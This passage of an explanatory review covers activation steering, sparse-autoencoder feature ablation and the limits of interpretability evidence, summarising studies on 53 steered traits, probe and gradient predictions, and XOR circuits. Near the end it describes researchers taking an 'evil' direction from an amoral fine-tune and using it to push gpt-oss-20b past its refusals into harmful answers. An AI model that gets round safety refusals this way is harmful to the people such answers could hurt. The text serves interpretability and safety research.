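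2. Llama answers every question under all ten instructions, which gives 400 responses.
3. A third model rates how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers discard responses that don't match their instruction.
4. They average the activations over the remaining responses of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The result is the trait's direction, v.

Karny and colleagues used these directions to predict how a chatbot would behave. To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations x at one layer, each time the model processes a word:

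x′ = x + αv.

With α = 0 the model is unchanged. Raising α in steps shows how the behaviour responds to the dose, as in a drug trial.

Ablation removes a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the activations into features with strengths f and directions d, plus an error:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error.

To ablate feature j, the researcher subtracts only its contribution, fⱼdⱼ, from the activation. A milder version sets the feature to its average strength instead of zero. If steering with a flattery feature increases flattery, the feature can produce it, and if ablating the feature reduces flattery, the model was relying on it.

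### Steering 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues tried to steer two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, towards each of 53 traits. They used five steering strengths at several layers, and had gpt-oss-20b rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers showed each trait.

Steering raised Qwen's score for hyperbole by 42 points on average, and scores at a given setting typically had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting an effect that large with 80% power would take only four independent answers with steering and four without. A 10-point gain would take about 36 in each condition. The team collected up to 200 answers, which a computer can generate quickly.

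They sorted the traits into three classes:

- **Natural:** the unsteered model already scores at least 70, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the unsteered score is below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds less than that, or the researchers cannot obtain the examples they need to find a direction.

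| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for clinicians, such as empathy | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| 19 general, such as sycophancy | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| 8 for teaching children, such as patience | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| 9 for AI agents, such as resourcefulness | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| All 53 | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 6 |

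Steering strengthened 28 traits in one model and 18 in the other. Most of the remaining traits were already strong, and a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only 5 points. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer away from the traits, so their results don't show whether the directions control the traits that the models show without steering. Steering towards a trait could also weaken it. When they steered gpt-oss-20b towards humour, its humour score fell by 27 points on average.

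The classes are approximate, since changing the required gain from 10 points to 5 or 15 reclassified up to ten traits per model. The team also did not steer with random directions of the same length, which would have shown whether the effects were specific to each trait. This control matters for hallucination, which was among the most steerable traits in Qwen, because steering strongly in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model might well hallucinate.

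The directions can also interfere with each other. The researchers steered Qwen towards all 171 possible pairs of general traits, one pair at a time. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered alone.

One failure shows why an intractable trait may still be present in a model. When its instructions included "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to find a direction for the trait. The researchers instead took the direction from a public version fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 62, with a standard deviation of 44, so some answers were very evil and others were hardly evil at all. Sometimes the model began to reason towards a harmful answer and then refused.

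### Do correlated features change behaviour?

A feature can correlate strongly with a behaviour and have no effect on it. Suppose two features are always active together, but only the second affects the model's answer. Both correlate equally well with the answer, but removing the first does not change it. Researchers can detect this confounding inside the network by ablating each feature separately.

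Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how often such mismatches occur. They used four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. These tasks test abilities rather than dispositions, but researchers choose features for both in similar ways.

They compared two ways of predicting the effect of changing a feature. The first used a probe that related the feature's strength to the probability of the right answer across prompts. The second used the gradient, which is the rate at which this probability responds to a tiny change in each activation. They multiplied the gradient by the planned change to predict the intervention's effect.

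The researchers then ablated the features and compared the results with the predictions. In a separate test, they removed sets of up to ten features and measured how many standard deviations the answer's log-probability changed on new prompts.

| Model | Direction of effect correct, probe | Direction of effect correct, gradient | Effect of removing features chosen by correlation | Effect of removing features chosen by gradient |
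|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 92% | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 91% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 93% | 0.13 | 2.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 97% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The probe read each feature only at the end of the prompt, where many features were never active. For those features it predicted no effect, which counted as wrong, so its low scores do not mean that it did worse than a coin toss. When the probe and the gradient both predicted a clear effect, they predicted the same direction about two thirds of the time (217 of 331 cases).

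The probe was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. For each task, Guo and colleagues took the ten features with the steepest probe slopes and steered the model slightly with each one. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times larger than the actual effects. The gradient predicted the right direction for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and predicted the size almost exactly.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by a statistical importance score raised this only to 0.353, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The team picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

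The comparison of feature sets is biased towards the gradient, because the researchers had used it to look for sets with large ablation effects. Still, the gradient did better than correlation on new prompts in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did better than the importance score, which allows for overlap between features, in 23 of the 28, but the average difference could have been due to chance.

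Gradients are also reliable only for fairly small changes. When the team steered with features at five times their highest normal strength, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the features chosen by the importance score. Researchers who steer strongly still have to measure the effect directly.

### Several explanations can fit one network

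Even a successful intervention may not narrow the possible causes to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every possible explanation of it.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

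They also searched in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Units matched a step if changing them had the same effect on the output as changing that step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible.

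Increasing the hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several logical rules at once had fewer explanations, possibly because they had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't should explain why.

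Steering directions may not be unique either. For small changes,

change in output ≈ αJv,

where J contains the gradients of all the outputs. If some other direction v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this with five traits in two models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the original one made little difference, with an average Cohen's d of 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other.

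They also found each trait's direction by two different methods. The two directions for each trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on behaviour differed by less than d = 0.27. The effects would also be similar if neither direction changed the behaviour much, so the result is convincing only where steering clearly worked. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports the conclusion with a different method. It found that different sets of training prompts gave different directions for the same behaviour, but that these directions performed similarly overall.

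Someone who only wants to reduce flattery can use any direction that does so. The choice matters more for monitoring, because two directions that steer a model identically can give different readings of the same activations, and whether a warning is triggered might depend on which one is used.

### Hidden causes and artificial ones

Ablation can miss a cause when a model has a backup. Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model flatter users. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a known problem in language models, called the hydra effect. Removing both features would reveal the cause, but a researcher who doesn't know which two to remove may have to search many pairs, and an SAE with 16,384 features has 134 million.

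Steering can lead to the opposite mistake. It may activate a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary prompts, just as electrically stimulating the brain can move a person's arm without showing why people wave. The steered model then flatters users through a different mechanism from the unsteered one. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over one method that may have this problem. The method's defenders replied that its explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling a model.

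Researchers can check for a dormant pathway by examining the model without steering. If a feature normally causes flattery, it should be active when the unsteered model flatters users, and removing it then should reduce the flattery, unless another mechanism compensates.

### From one model to the next

If researchers choose two models at random and steering works in both, they can be 95% confident only that it works in at least 22% of similar models. If it works in ten out of ten, that lower bound rises to 74%. Zeng and colleagues did not choose their two models at random, and the models differed considerably on general traits. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

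Steering can also work on some prompts and fail on others in the same model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted the failures into types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the activations for the prompt pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not representing the concept for that prompt. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the output was highly sensitive to small changes in the activations. Averaging over prompts can hide such failures, so a modest average might reflect a large effect on half the prompts and none on the rest.

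### Are behavioural tests enough?

The most direct way to measure a model's disposition is to watch its behaviour. Researchers also judge internal features by their effects on behaviour, so mechanistic evidence depends on good behavioural tests. Behavioural tests also take fewer resources and work on models whose activations outsiders cannot read.

The results for the 53 traits partly support this view. The full steering tests took about 13 hours per trait on a graphics processor. Zeng and colleagues also predicted each trait's class from the unsteered model's answers to 20 to 40 prompts, and were right for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the prediction and the full test both use the same unsteered score to decide whether a trait can be natural.

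The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when the behaviour is rare or the situation is unfamiliar. If a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 in a million conversations. That limit applies only to conversations like the ones they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that behaviour alone cannot identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Two models could therefore do equally well on a test and behave differently elsewhere.

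Internal evidence can be hard to interpret. Intervening on the evil direction in gpt-oss-20b made the model, which normally refuses, give harmful answers. The behavioural tests may have missed something dangerous. Alternatively, the researchers may have created the behaviour by altering the model, and on this view a tendency that appears only after such a change is not a disposition of the original. The first interpretation matters more if outsiders can modify the model, and the second if they can only talk to it.

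Measuring how often a model flatters users on a defined set of prompts requires only a good behavioural sample, but explaining why it flatters them requires an intervention. What is required to predict its behaviour in new situations is disputed. For example, the attention heads of the networks trained to judge brackets predicted fairly well which of two rules each network would follow on new strings. Testing the networks on the right strings also revealed the difference, but the researchers had to know which strings to try.
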